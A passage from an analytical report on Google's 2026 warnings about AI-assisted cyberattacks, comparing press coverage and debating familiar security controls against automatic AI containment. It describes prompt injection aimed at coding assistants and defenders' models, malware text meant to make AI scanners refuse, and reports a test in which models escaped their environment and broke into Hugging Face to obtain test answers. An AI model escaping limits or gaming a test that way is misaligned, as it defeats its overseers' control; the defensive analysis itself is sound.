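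An account that only stores code or publishes a website doesn't need permission to switch on AI services or rent graphics processors. Under least privilege, the account the intruder used would have lacked those permissions, and the cloud provider would have refused the requests, however quickly the intruder sent them. The intruder might still have stolen code, but could not have used that account to run up the bill.

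If the account did have the permissions, its quota would have limited the number of machines. A company that never uses graphics processors can keep its quota for them at zero, so that any request to raise it is a strong warning sign. An alert about the request gives the company a chance to act before the large costs begin. In September, Lojo recommended reviewing such requests. Vanderlee and Carrera, who write about software packages, concentrate on other warning signs.

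Later reports give an idea of what a delay can cost. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) says Google reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives a total of up to $1 million for some organisations. At $100,000 a day, charges would reach that total in ten days, so a company that waits for its monthly invoice may not notice in time. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says attackers can run up $100,000 in minutes. If that is right, an alert that a person has to read is too slow, and only a hard limit would work.

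Central logging means collecting records from all of a company's systems in one place. GitHub's records would contain the use of the token, and the cloud provider's records would contain the new AI services, new machines and quota request. Each event might look like ordinary work by itself, but together they look much more like an intrusion.

Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies to set an alert for any use of a long-lived key from an unfamiliar address or region. In the April case, this alert could have given the earliest warning, before the intruder switched anything on. The six-hour campaign's traffic came from a victim's machines with good reputations, but the alert might still have helped, because a reputable address can be unfamiliar to the company that owns the key.

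Vanderlee and Carrera tell companies to write and rehearse response plans for particular attacks, such as the theft of credentials from a build system, so that staff know what to do after an alert. In the April case, containing the attack would have meant revoking the token, finding and revoking any credentials the intruder had created, and shutting down the machines.

### Proprietary models

Google's companion posts contain much less about protecting a company's own AI models, but the general measures still apply to the extortion cases. Least privilege reduces the number of accounts that can read the model files. Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to transfer a large copy out, and logs may reveal the attempt. All of these measures have to work before the transfer is complete.

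Distillation needs a different defence because the people doing it use the model through its normal service. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent distillation attempts by private companies around the world and expected other businesses with AI models to face them soon. Limiting questions per account does not help much if someone has thousands of accounts.

In May, Google suggested that model providers look for the services attackers use to pool accounts. These services spread requests from many users across many accounts so that no single account stands out. A provider that examines the network addresses behind the accounts may discover that hundreds of the accounts belong to the same operation. Google made the suggestion to stop attackers from hiding their use of AI, but the same analysis should help against distillation. The suggestion is of little use to organizations that only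 use another company's model, such as a hospital.

### What Google did itself

Some of Google's countermeasures are available only to the operator of a model or service. Mitchell reports that Google disrupted several of the September campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its model safety systems and internal security controls.

Google had described this process in more detail in May. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past Gemini's safeguards, Google can train the model to refuse similar requests. It can also train a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, to flag such requests. Google also worked with the maker of the software affected by the AI-developed zero-day, and thinks the early discovery may have prevented the planned mass attack.

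Disabling an account often interrupts an attacker only briefly. In May, Google reported that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. An attacker with such a script can replace a lost account cheaply. Neither disabling accounts nor improving Gemini's safeguards affects open-weight models like those Google suspects UNC6508 of running.

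### Google's products and AI for defence

Google sells some of the tools that its guidance recommends, and its web page for the September report invites readers to request a demonstration of one of them, Google Threat Intelligence. The products it promotes around the September report and its companion posts include:

- VirusTotal Code Insight, which uses AI to work out what a file would do, including a file of plain text instructions for an AI agent.
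- Google Threat Intelligence, a service that connects suspicious files with known attackers and campaigns.
- Assured Open Source Software, which supplies open-source packages with signed provenance.
- OSV-Scanner, an open-source tool that checks a program's components against a database of known flaws.
- AI Threat Defense, which Mandiant links to in September as an "always-on, machine-speed defense". In November Google promoted it as using Gemini against autonomous attacks.

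Google also has two AI agents for finding and fixing software flaws. Big Sleep looks for unknown vulnerabilities, and Google credits it with helping to find one that attackers were about to use. CodeMender, which Google still called experimental in May, tries to repair vulnerabilities automatically. Both agents act earlier than most of the other measures, by helping to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but they don't protect against leaked tokens.

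The case for AI scanning is strongest for the files that coding assistants follow, because a language model can read their plain-English instructions. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra give several examples that Code Insight flagged while most or all other scanners found nothing. But these are Google's examples of its own product, and the post does not report how many malicious files Code Insight missed or how often it raised false alarms. One of the extensions it flagged was a coding assistant that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra considered probably benign.

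An AI scanner can also miss malicious code if it refuses to read the whole file. UNC6780 put text about nuclear and biological weapons at the top of some malicious files, SiliconANGLE reports, probably to make AI scanners refuse to read further. A company can reduce this risk by blocking any file that its scanner refuses to examine.

### What is new since May

The May edition of the *AI Threat Tracker* had little practical advice for ordinary companies. Its clearest recommendation, about pooled accounts, was for model providers. Mandiant repeated it almost unchanged in September. The May edition also described how VirusTotal had begun scanning every add-on in the public marketplace of OpenClaw, an AI agent. For most other questions, Google referred developers to its Secure AI Framework, a general guide to building AI systems safely.

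By September companies had much more specific instructions, including the seven-day limit on tokens and the 24-hour cooldown on packages. The advice on coding assistants is also newer. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra published theirs the day after the May edition, and in September Mandiant published checks for packages that an assistant recommends. Much of the rest, such as least privilege and central logging, was standard security practice long before attackers had language models.

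Google added more to this guidance in the autumn. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026), published on 24 September, is a plan for securing the whole software development process. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, contains advice specifically on defending against intrusions that AI agents carry out at machine speed.

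## How the security press reported the warning

Google estimates that its September report takes 43 minutes to read. Techzine lists its article about the report as a two-minute read, and Channel Insider, a trade site for companies that resell and manage technology, lists Lojo's article as a three-minute read. Far more people probably read a short article than the whole report, and those readers' idea of the warning depended on what a journalist chose to include.

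The table compares ten articles from 8 to 10 September. The column on limits covers what Google said attackers had not yet managed to do with AI.

| Outlet | Headline or opening claim | Hultquist's statement | Google's limits | Advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITPro | "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" | In full | None | None |
| SecurityWeek | AI gives weaker attackers the reach of a nation state | No | None | None |
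| SiliconANGLE | Attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours | Partly paraphrased | No fully autonomous attack pipelines seen | None |
| Infosecurity Magazine | AI coding tools are now a prime target | In full, at the end | None | None |
| Lojo, Channel Insider | AI agent attacks put service providers and cloud customers at risk | Shortened | None | Separate customers' systems, tighten access, watch computing use, respond faster |
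| CyberInsider | Attackers are building agents that scan, fix failures and harvest credentials | No | No end-to-end discovery and use of zero-days seen | Restrict and replace credentials, watch computing use, protect agents' settings files |
| eSecurity Planet | Hackers are turning AI agents into attack tools | No | No fully autonomous attack seen | Stronger logins, credential rotation, least privilege, central logging |
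| Techzine | Hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI | No | None | None |
| Morris, National CIO Review | AI agents are taking over more of the attack workflow | No | No fully autonomous use of zero-days seen; no breakthrough in influence operations | None |
| Mitchell, SecurityBrief | Google warns of AI-powered attacks in live operations | No | Influence operations only | None |

Four of the ten articles report that Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, assumes every attacker uses AI, and four report a limit on how far attackers had automated their work. Only SiliconANGLE has both. ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine and Lojo don't mention that Google had yet to see agents run a whole attack. CyberInsider, eSecurity Planet and Morris report a limit but leave out Hultquist's assumption.

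### Differences in emphasis

Of the ten outlets, only ITPro put Hultquist's sentence in its headline, which makes the number of attackers using AI look like the report's main finding. The rest of the article describes particular incidents, which can't show what all attackers do.

SiliconANGLE led with the six-hour campaign and wrote that speed worries Hultquist most. Its readers would wonder how fast they could respond, and might hardly notice the claim that all attackers use AI.

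SecurityWeek focused on the weaker attackers, and its headline about nation-state-level reach goes further than the evidence. ITPro reported that the six-hour attacker worked at a scale usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups, but did not compare the attacker to a state. Scale is also only one part of a government hacking group's capability. The Chinese group UNC6508 stayed in some research networks undetected for more than a year, and collecting passwords in bulk does not demonstrate that kind of skill.

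Infosecurity Magazine opened with attacks on coding tools and put the six-hour campaign in a list near the end. This emphasis is probably the most useful for a software company, which can check its own coding assistants today. But the article is mainly about attacks on AI, and has less on how many attackers use it.

Lojo wrote for managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses. An intruder who takes over one provider's administrator account may expose several of its customers at once, and Lojo worries that agents could reach them all before anyone responds. The article gives no example of this happening to a provider, but the concern is reasonable, since the six-hour attacker used one organisation's cloud account to steal credentials from many others.

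Two sites outside the specialist security press emphasized other details. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* led with how UNC6780 put text about weapons in its malware to deter AI scanners. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* concentrated on groups linked to China, Russia and Iran. It also pointed out that Google is one of the companies building the technology that makes hackers' work easier.

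### Where the retellings differ from Google's account

Most of the coverage kept Hultquist's word "assume". ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine and Lojo quote it, and SiliconANGLE calls the claim a working assumption. Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, an article for the news site Cybersecurity Dive, is more cautious than Hultquist and writes that defenders should expect AI "to potentially play some role" in future attacks. ITPro's headline, however, gave the claim extra authority by crediting "Google cyber researchers" with a comment that one analyst made to journalists.

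Journalists more often turned a suspicion into a fact when they described individual cases:

- In May, GTIG believed that an attacker had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. SiliconANGLE calls this "the first confirmed case".
- SiliconANGLE and Morris write that the six-hour attacker was "suspected" of acting for money. The Hacker News, ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine and CyberInsider drop that word.
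- Google thought UNC6780's text about weapons was "likely" meant to make AI scanners refuse a file, according to Lojo. CTech states the purpose as fact and describes the text as weapon "schematics", which would mean that the malware contained actual designs. SiliconANGLE describes it as extreme requests about such weapons, which is much less alarming.
- UNC6508 targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. ITPro turned these into "US medical facilities", and so a reader might picture hospitals under attack.

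A more serious problem is that ITPro opens its article by saying the attackers used AI agents both to compromise a cloud resource and to carry out the theft, all in under six hours. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the threat actor used a chatbot, a prompt and instructions to "plan, build, and execute" the credential harvesting. That quote doesn't mention the break-in, which ITPro's own later paragraphs place before the agents' work. If agents had also broken in, they would have run nearly the whole attack, which is close to what Google said it had not seen. ITPro didn't report that Google had said this, so its readers had no reason to doubt the opening.

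Headlines in which agents do the stealing, such as The Hacker News's, are a milder simplification because they omit only the person who instructed the agents.

CyberInsider writes that the attacker built and launched the operation within six hours, which leaves open that the theft went on for days afterwards. By Google's account, the attacker also carried it out in that time, so the collecting itself must have taken less than six hours. Without that detail, a defender might expect to have time to act after the launch.

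The outlets also describe the human role differently. eSecurity Planet says agents coordinate parts of an attack "under human direction", while CTech says they execute vast credential harvesting campaigns "without human oversight". Google is partly responsible for the stronger version, because GTIG uses the phrase "without human oversight" about systems that make dynamic decisions, in a passage Gizmodo quotes. However, an agent that decides how to fix an error without asking anyone is doing much less than one that runs a whole campaign unsupervised. ITPro is clearer here than in its opening, because it names the tasks that needed no manual intervention.

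A few errors come from mixing up separate things. SecurityWeek credits the six-hour campaign to UNC6780, and Techzine confuses it with Recon. SecurityWeek also writes that the trend began with prompt injection into companies' AI systems, but the progression in Google's report starts with attackers using chatbots through ordinary prompts. Prompt injection instead targets somebody else's AI by hiding instructions in material it will read, as UNC6780 did.

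Hultquist's wording may have added to the confusion. He called the six-hour case a "mass exploitation campaign", but the term in the report is mass credential harvesting. Mass exploitation usually means breaking into many systems through the same flaw, which sounds worse than collecting passwords and keys. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities, so his phrase may be accurate, but reporters didn't say which flaws the agents used or how many systems they entered.

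Finally, the coverage differs on what Google had not seen. eSecurity Planet and SiliconANGLE report that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks, while CyberInsider and Morris report only that it had seen none involving zero-days. The narrower version is probably closer to Google's text, because a journalist summarising a long report is more likely to leave out a detail about zero-days than to invent one. The broader version is also more reassuring than it should be, especially for a company that is slow to install updates.

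### Advice that came from journalists

Three of the ten articles offer advice, each in the writer's own words and without attributing it to Google. Lojo's advice is the longest and the most specific to its readers. Lojo advises service providers to isolate each customer's credentials and separate customers' systems more strictly, so that one stolen identity does not give access to all of them. Lojo also advises them to watch for unusual software deployments, quota requests and computing costs, which a provider may notice before the customer does. Watching for these signs would have been useful in the April LLMjacking case, where the intruder left all of them.

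Lojo also suggests that providers may need to inspect package attestations (signed provenance), although these would be valid in the UNC6780 attack the article describes. The suggestion to inspect the instruction files that coding tools read is better because the malware changes those files.

eSecurity Planet recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login that requires something a fake website cannot capture, such as a hardware key. This protects people's accounts well. It does much less for access tokens, because a program that presents a valid token normally doesn't have to pass a second check. The April intruder got in with a token, and UNC6780 steals tokens from automated build systems. The article's other recommendations, including least privilege and credential rotation (replacing passwords and keys regularly), apply more directly to these cases.

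CyberInsider gives one sentence of advice, and every item in it matches something in Google's report. It advises companies to tightly restrict cloud credentials, replace any that have leaked, and monitor unusual computing and API usage (requests that programs send to a service), which could reveal LLMjacking. It also advises them to treat agents' configuration files as sensitive, since UNC6780 plants instructions in files of this kind.

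None of the three articles mentions Google's July recommendation to wait 24 hours before installing new packages. Google published it separately from the September report, so a journalist who worked only from the report could easily have missed it.

The three articles are also not fully independent, because TechnologyAdvice owns both Channel Insider and eSecurity Planet. TechnologyAdvice discloses that some companies whose products appear on its sites pay it. Neither article recommends a particular product, so these payments are a weak reason to distrust the advice.

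### How much comment came from outside Google

All ten articles are based on Google's report, and some add Hultquist's comment on it, so they don't independently confirm the claim. None quotes a victim, a police force or a rival company that investigates break-ins on whether they see the same thing.

ITPro is the only one of the ten to quote an outside expert on the findings. Ronald Lewis, head of cybersecurity governance at the software security company Black Duck, told it that the risks are "evolving faster than many organizations can quantify, measure, and govern". He listed AI models, agents, prompts and data among the things security teams now have to protect. His remarks support Google's general concern but give no evidence about how many attackers use AI. He is independent of Google, but he is not a disinterested observer, because Black Duck sells security products.

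The Hacker News did some further reporting, although its source was again Google. GTIG told it how UNC6780's two credential stealers differ. The group used the older one, SANDCLOCK, in March and April 2026, mainly against cloud systems running Linux. DUSTMAKER replaced it from April and was designed for the automated systems that build software. GTIG said only DUSTMAKER tampers with AI assistants' folders and tries to deter AI scanners. UNC6780 therefore seems to have added these techniques only in the spring, a few months before Google's warning.

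Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek described Google as "straddling both sides of this war" because it develops Gemini and also tries to stop attackers. He expected AI to add speed and scale without changing the basic contest between attackers and defenders, since new software will always bring new vulnerabilities. His is the most sceptical reading among the ten, but he bases it on the history of computer security and offers no new data. eSecurity Planet cited one piece of outside evidence, a simulated attack in which an AI agent breached a company network in ten hours.

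AI helped write some of the commentary. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, used AI to write a note on the subject and published it without formal review. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a summary marked as AI-generated. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says such entries do not represent its official views. The summary lists extortion among the attacks that criminals automate with agents. In the extortion cases the press described, however, the criminals stole AI models and research, and no outlet reported that they had used agents to do it.

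## Two views of what defenders should change

Even if a company accepts everything Google reported in September, security professionals disagree about whether it should do anything differently. Some would tell it to finish work it already knew about, such as strengthening logins and installing patches, because attackers with AI mostly use familiar techniques. Others would say that its staff can no longer respond fast enough, so software has to contain intrusions without waiting for them. If the first group is right, a company needs the same defences whether or not all threat actors use AI.

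### The case for familiar controls

Red Canary, which monitors its customers' systems for intruders, states this view most fully in *AI-powered threats*. It calls such threats "an evolution in tooling, not a revolution in attack techniques" and compares language models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, established toolkits that already save skilled attackers time. An intruder who uses a model still has to get in, gain permissions, move to other machines and copy the data, and these steps leave much the same traces in the same logs.

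Defenders seldom know whether an attacker used AI. Red Canary says it has "almost certainly" detected numerous threats that involved AI at some point in their development, but it has limited ability to tell them apart from the rest. The second most common threat it detected in 2025, JustAskJacky, was a working AI chatbot that answered users' questions while running hidden commands in the background. A security team has to catch those commands regardless of how good the chatbot is.

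Many familiar controls also work however fast an attack moves, because the company sets them up beforehand. A login that requires a hardware key stops an attacker who has only a stolen password. A patch blocks an agent that tries a flaw a thousand times a minute as well as it blocks a person who tries it once. This is probably the best argument for familiar controls, although it applies much more to prevention than to monitoring, where somebody still has to react.

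People who investigate break-ins often find that the victim had neglected something simple. *Resilience in the AI era* (Brown, 2026) describes a European organisation that had exposed all its servers to the internet, including the most valuable ones, with weak passwords and no second login check, so its attackers did not need AI. Brown, a former police detective who leads investigations for the security company NCC Group, points out that companies can identify their most important systems, patch them and enforce least privilege without AI. He thinks most companies would gain more from doing this reliably than from buying AI.

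The FBI has a similar view. At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September, the FBI's Bilnoski said that speed and capability were increasing with AI but that how attackers get in "still stays the same", CIO Dive reported. Earlier in the year, the FBI ran a two-month campaign, Operation Winter SHIELD, to promote ten controls against the weaknesses its investigators see most often. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, gave an example on the bureau's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast. In a campaign against customers of the data company Snowflake, attackers used passwords that had been on criminal markets since 2020, and some still worked, so the attackers didn't need to move quickly.

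AI can be central to an old kind of operation. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs under false identities. They alter photographs with AI, disguise their faces in video interviews, and use coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. Lying to get a job predates AI, and an employer can still check a new recruit's identity in person and limit the recruit's access.

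MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published in September on security researcher Marcus Hutchins's website, sharply criticizes talk of machine speed. In the subtitle, Hutchins advises defenders to "stop trying to fight AI with AI". He has studied the source code and internal settings of some of the largest criminal operations, and says attackers have been bombarding the internet with automated hacking attempts for decades. He therefore looks at what criminals already automate and asks whether generative AI would improve it. He expects attacks to keep accelerating, as they have for many years, but disagrees with Google about whether there has been a break in that trend.

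Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne also wants businesses to concentrate on hardening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor AI agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, although this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Both men were talking mainly about AI companies' own agents that had got onto the internet and hacked real systems, rather than about criminals. Still, they would apply established controls even to an attacker that is entirely software.

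Several governments also put the basics ahead of AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026) reported that official Australian advice treats AI for defence as a medium-term goal, for after agencies have reduced the number of systems they expose and dealt with outdated ones. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, is more positive about AI but adds that strong fundamentals "remain most important".

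### When companies neglect the basics

Security professionals have recommended these controls for many years, but many companies still lack them. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that far too many significant incidents are possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", Computer Weekly reported. Brown would count this as evidence for his view, but it also suggests that repeating the advice is unlikely to be enough.

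One reason, which Red Canary concedes, is that getting the fundamentals right has proved "expensive and complicated". Bilnoski said that some organisations find the FBI's ten controls hard to implement. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle with best practice as "trailing-edge organizations". It argues that most companies fit this description and that debates about AI and security tend to overlook them.

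Smaller companies are also attacked. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports, citing the telecoms company Verizon, that at least one in five incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those involved a software vulnerability. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered threats.

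AI may also make patching, one of the basics, harder. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that Adamski, Mandiant's founder Kevin Mandia and the security executive Alex Stamos said in March that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. If so, a company that patched quickly enough in 2024 could fall behind even if it still patches at the same speed.

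Advocates of familiar controls reasonably reply that a company that does not know which accounts it has, or keeps no useful logs, is poorly placed to automate its response, because the software would have little information to act on. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) largely took this view in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They listed steps such as faster patching and replacing unsupported systems, and said these are "not new, but are now urgent".

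Companies can also reduce the work. Brown advises them to decide what to patch first by asking whether a system faces the internet, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and how quickly the company could recover. In its guidance for large organisations, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, suggests moving internet-facing services to cloud providers that take responsibility for patching. This would probably help a small company more than another list of controls, though it leaves the company dependent on the provider.

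Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks AI threatens the principle behind the familiar controls as well as their application. That principle is defence in depth, which means putting several layers of protection between an attacker and anything valuable. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his argument that this approach breaks down against adaptive attackers who work at large scale. Lohn was responding to a report by Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

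For example, suppose a company has three layers of defense, and each independently stops 90 percent of attempts. Each attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. A human team that makes 20 attempts has about a 2 percent chance of success, while agents that make 1,000 attempts have about a 63 percent chance.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has some chance of getting through each layer and that the defender does nothing in the meantime. But if an account lacks a permission, repeating a request that needs it won't help the attacker. Hundreds of failed attempts should also set off alarms, although these only help if someone acts on them in time. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm that summarised advice from the UK's data protection regulator, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Lohn's. It says the basics alone are not enough against AI-powered risks, so companies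 need layers that can contain the damage when one control fails.

### The case for automatic response

In many companies, security software raises an alert, which waits in a queue until an analyst reads it. If the alert seems serious, the analyst passes it to someone authorized to disable an account or disconnect a machine, who may need approval from the people who depend on that system. Lojo argues that this process collapses when an attacker goes from scanning to stolen credentials in under six hours. If such an attack starts at eleven at night and sets off an alert at midnight, the credentials will have been stolen more than three hours before an analyst arrives at eight the next morning.

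Hultquist had made the argument at more length on the FBI podcast around the end of January 2026. He said that attackers and defenders were entering a "speed game", and that armed forces had already learned that to respond at that speed, "you're going to have to automate as well".

Hultquist was most worried about criminals because, unlike spies, extortionists have to contact their victims to demand money, so the victims will find out about the break-in anyway. Extortionists therefore lose little by being noticed and can move through a network as fast as their tools allow. He also said that ransomware and extortion make up most of his organisation's business, so these are the attackers an ordinary company is most likely to face.

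Hultquist would begin with software flaws. Companies have taken a long time to deploy fixes, and he thinks they will have to repair vulnerable systems "nearly instantaneously" or take them offline until they can. This is hard to reconcile with Google's later advice to wait 24 hours before installing a new package, since an update installed in a hurry can itself be malicious. As a partial solution, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends suppliers that deliver tested security patches separately from new features, which makes installing the patches automatically less risky.

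He also sees a use for AI in detection. Some intruders avoid malware and use the victim's own administrative tools, so they look like IT staff. They may be detectable because they work at odd hours or do things the real employee never does, and an AI system can search far more records for such signs than a person can. Leatherman suggested that companies start with internet-facing devices and the logins of users who could do serious damage, instead of covering the whole network.

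Hultquist considers recovery as important as a fast response. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect never to be hacked, and wants companies to practise getting back online or working without the affected systems. He said some organisations in Ukraine restored service so quickly that nobody noticed the attacks until the organisations announced them. He was talking about attacks on critical infrastructure in general, but fast recovery would help just as much after attacks by AI agents.

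Others emphasise automation more. Senior Executive's *AI-Operated Cyberattacks* quotes a commentator, Salodkar, who wants automated containment for high-risk behaviour because "human-only review will be too slow". IBM says advanced models are shortening attacks from weeks to days or hours, while most security teams still work through manual reviews and approvals. *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a milder view from the AI security expert Yagub Rahimov, who thinks human-led defences may struggle against swarms of agents but sees no need to panic.

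Mick Baccio of the software company Splunk is between the two camps. In *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*, he tells executives that they need not prepare for fully autonomous attacks yet. He expects attackers to do the same work as before at five to ten times the pace, though he gives no source for that figure. He recommends that security teams escalate a rapid burst of activity even when each alert in it looks minor, because the speed may be the best sign that an AI agent is at work. This would change what analysts look at first, and a company could do it without letting software shut anything down.

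### What the advocates sell

Most of the people in this debate work for organisations with a commercial interest in it.

| Who | What they recommend | What their employer sells |
|---|---|---|
| Red Canary | Familiar controls, with automation to keep pace | Monitoring of customers' systems and help with threats |
| Brown | Familiar controls, tested recovery and practice at making decisions | NCC Group's consulting and incident response |
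| Five Eyes agencies, in the NSA statement | Familiar controls at once, and AI for defence | Nothing |
| Hultquist | Automatic response, near-instant fixes and fast recovery | Google's threat intelligence and AI security products |
| IBM | Less manual review, and AI for defence | AI security services and consulting |
| Baccio | New procedures for faster attacks | Splunk's software for collecting and searching logs |

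The companies' recommendations match the products they sell fairly well. According to an announcement republished by CIO Influence, attacks at machine speed increasingly outmatch manual processes. The same announcement introduces IBM Autonomous Security, a "machine speed service" made up of AI agents. Google promotes its AI Threat Defense in similar terms. Red Canary and NCC Group benefit from the opposite message, since a company that finds the basics expensive and complicated is a likely customer for either.

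The government agencies favour familiar controls but do not reject automation. They have no products to sell, which is a modest reason to prefer their mixture of the two. They do, however, consult industry. In an update, the Australian Signals Directorate said that the advantage will depend on defenders adopting AI tools at least as quickly as attackers, and it thanked Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, for consulting on the update. It also warned that the tools only help organisations that can check and fix what they find.

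### How automatic containment can go wrong

When software acts on its own to contain an intrusion, a false alarm can stop legitimate work. For example, a hospital might automatically disable any account that reads hundreds of passwords and keys in a minute. This rule would probably stop agents that harvest credentials, but it might also disable the account that connects the hospital's booking system to its patient records.

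An attacker can also trigger the response on purpose. If repeated failed logins lock an account, an attacker who knows the administrators' usernames can lock them all out just before the main attack. This does not require a software flaw, because the lockout is working as the company configured it.

Containment systems that use language models are also vulnerable because they read logs and files that attackers can write to. An attacker could plant a log entry that describes a theft in progress as routine maintenance, or one that says a healthy server is infected and must be isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists this kind of prompt injection among the risks, along with false outputs and "oversight fatigue", in which people get tired of checking what the AI does. UNC6780's attempt to scare off AI scanners shows that attackers already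 write text aimed at defenders' models.

An automatic containment system is also an attractive target, because it needs permission to disable other accounts. Brown advises companies to find out which of their accounts could switch off security tools, and the system's own account would belong near the top of that list.

AI agents may also exceed their instructions without an attacker. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. The models escaped the test environment, partly through a zero-day, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. The Directorate warned that agents with access to a company's systems can cause failures that spread between systems. A containment agent should have its safeguards on and a much narrower task, but if it isolates a shared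 login server, it could still cut off every system that depends on that server.

The official reply is to limit what the software may do on its own. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Directorate says that autonomous actions should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and that people should approve high-impact ones. Revoking one build job's token is a good candidate for automation, because the company can issue another within minutes. The Directorate wants a person to approve restoring a system from backup, because that can destroy recent data. It also advises companies to test these tools in their own environment rather than rely on a vendor's demonstration.

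The Directorate also calls for human approval of "state-changing" actions, which include revoking a token or disconnecting a laptop. Its advice is consistent only if approval in advance counts as human approval. The Directorate probably means this, since elsewhere it expects AI to carry out several response plans at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

Approval in advance also partly addresses Brown's argument that technology cannot decide whether to take systems offline, because the answer depends on what the business can tolerate. The Directorate's guidance for large organisations asks boards to become more willing to accept brief outages of internet-facing services, including those caused by a faulty patch. A board that agrees to this has made the decision itself, and the software only carries it out. However, a board can't foresee every case, and even a reversible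 step may cause permanent harm, for example if a patient needs treatment during the hour that a hospital's records system is disconnected.

On the podcast, Hultquist, who served in the army, compared AI agents to young soldiers. The army gives a private clear orders but does not expect perfect judgement, so sergeants supervise, and some tasks require two people. He thinks companies could have observers check whether their agents are behaving properly. This is sensible but does not remove the trade-off, because a human observer who has to approve each step brings back the delay, while an AI observer may be misled by the same false log entry as the agent it supervises.

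The reply is therefore convincing for small actions, such as revoking a token or isolating a single laptop, where a mistake does little harm and a delay could do a lot. It is much less convincing for systems that a company cannot be without for an hour, where the case for a human decision is still strong.

### Where the two sides agree

The two views differ less in practice than in their slogans. Red Canary says that defenders should rely on automation, "AI or otherwise", to match attackers' speed. Senior Executive's Salodkar asks for strong identity controls and least privilege as well as automated containment. To counter Scattered Spider, a group that talks its way past company help desks, Hultquist advised making sure that staff feel able to refuse a request and pass it to a supervisor, which requires no AI.

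Both sides also accept that most attacks are familiar and getting faster. Sandle (2026), in *With AI-powered cyberattacks accelerating, defenders must adapt*, expects familiar attacks with far less human involvement. Townsend (2026), in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, reports that Steve Wallin of IBM thinks speed and scale make zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network), resilience and recovery more urgent. DeBolt (2026), in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, suggests that security leaders ask instead where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. DeBolt is president of Intel 471, which sells information about attackers and sponsored the article, but the suggestion is useful because an attack can become too fast for its victim to handle long before AI can run every part of it.

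Advocates of familiar controls and advocates of automatic response still disagree about how often people have time to act once an attacker has got past the preventive controls. Staff can contain an intrusion if they notice it, choose a response and carry it out before the attacker finishes. If the attacker needs a week after the first alert, a few hours' delay in handling that alert matters little, and the company should probably spend any extra money on basic controls. Even a well-staffed night shift will often be too late if the attacker needs only twenty minutes. Knowing how fast attacks now run could settle much of the disagreement.

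## Whether anyone can show that all attackers use AI

A company choosing between basic controls and automatic response also needs to know how likely it is to face an attacker who uses AI. Hultquist said to assume that every attacker does. A sceptic can reply that nobody can check this, because an outsider can't prove that a criminal never uses AI. Even if the claim is true, the words "in some capacity" cover even trivial use, so defenders learn little from it.

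Some sceptics also doubt that most criminals need AI. In *Fact vs Hype*, a January 2026 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the Microsoft security researcher Crane Hassold pointed out that some scam emails have barely changed since 2005 and still make money. He estimated that 90 to 95 percent of threat actors are after money, and thinks AI does little for people who want the most profit for the least work.

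The six-hour campaign is a counterexample, because its attacker apparently wanted money and had AI do most of the work. Hassold also dismissed talk of attackers producing zero-days with chatbots, a few months before Google reported what it believes was such a case. But neither example is a reason for criminals to change a method that already works.

### What each observer can see

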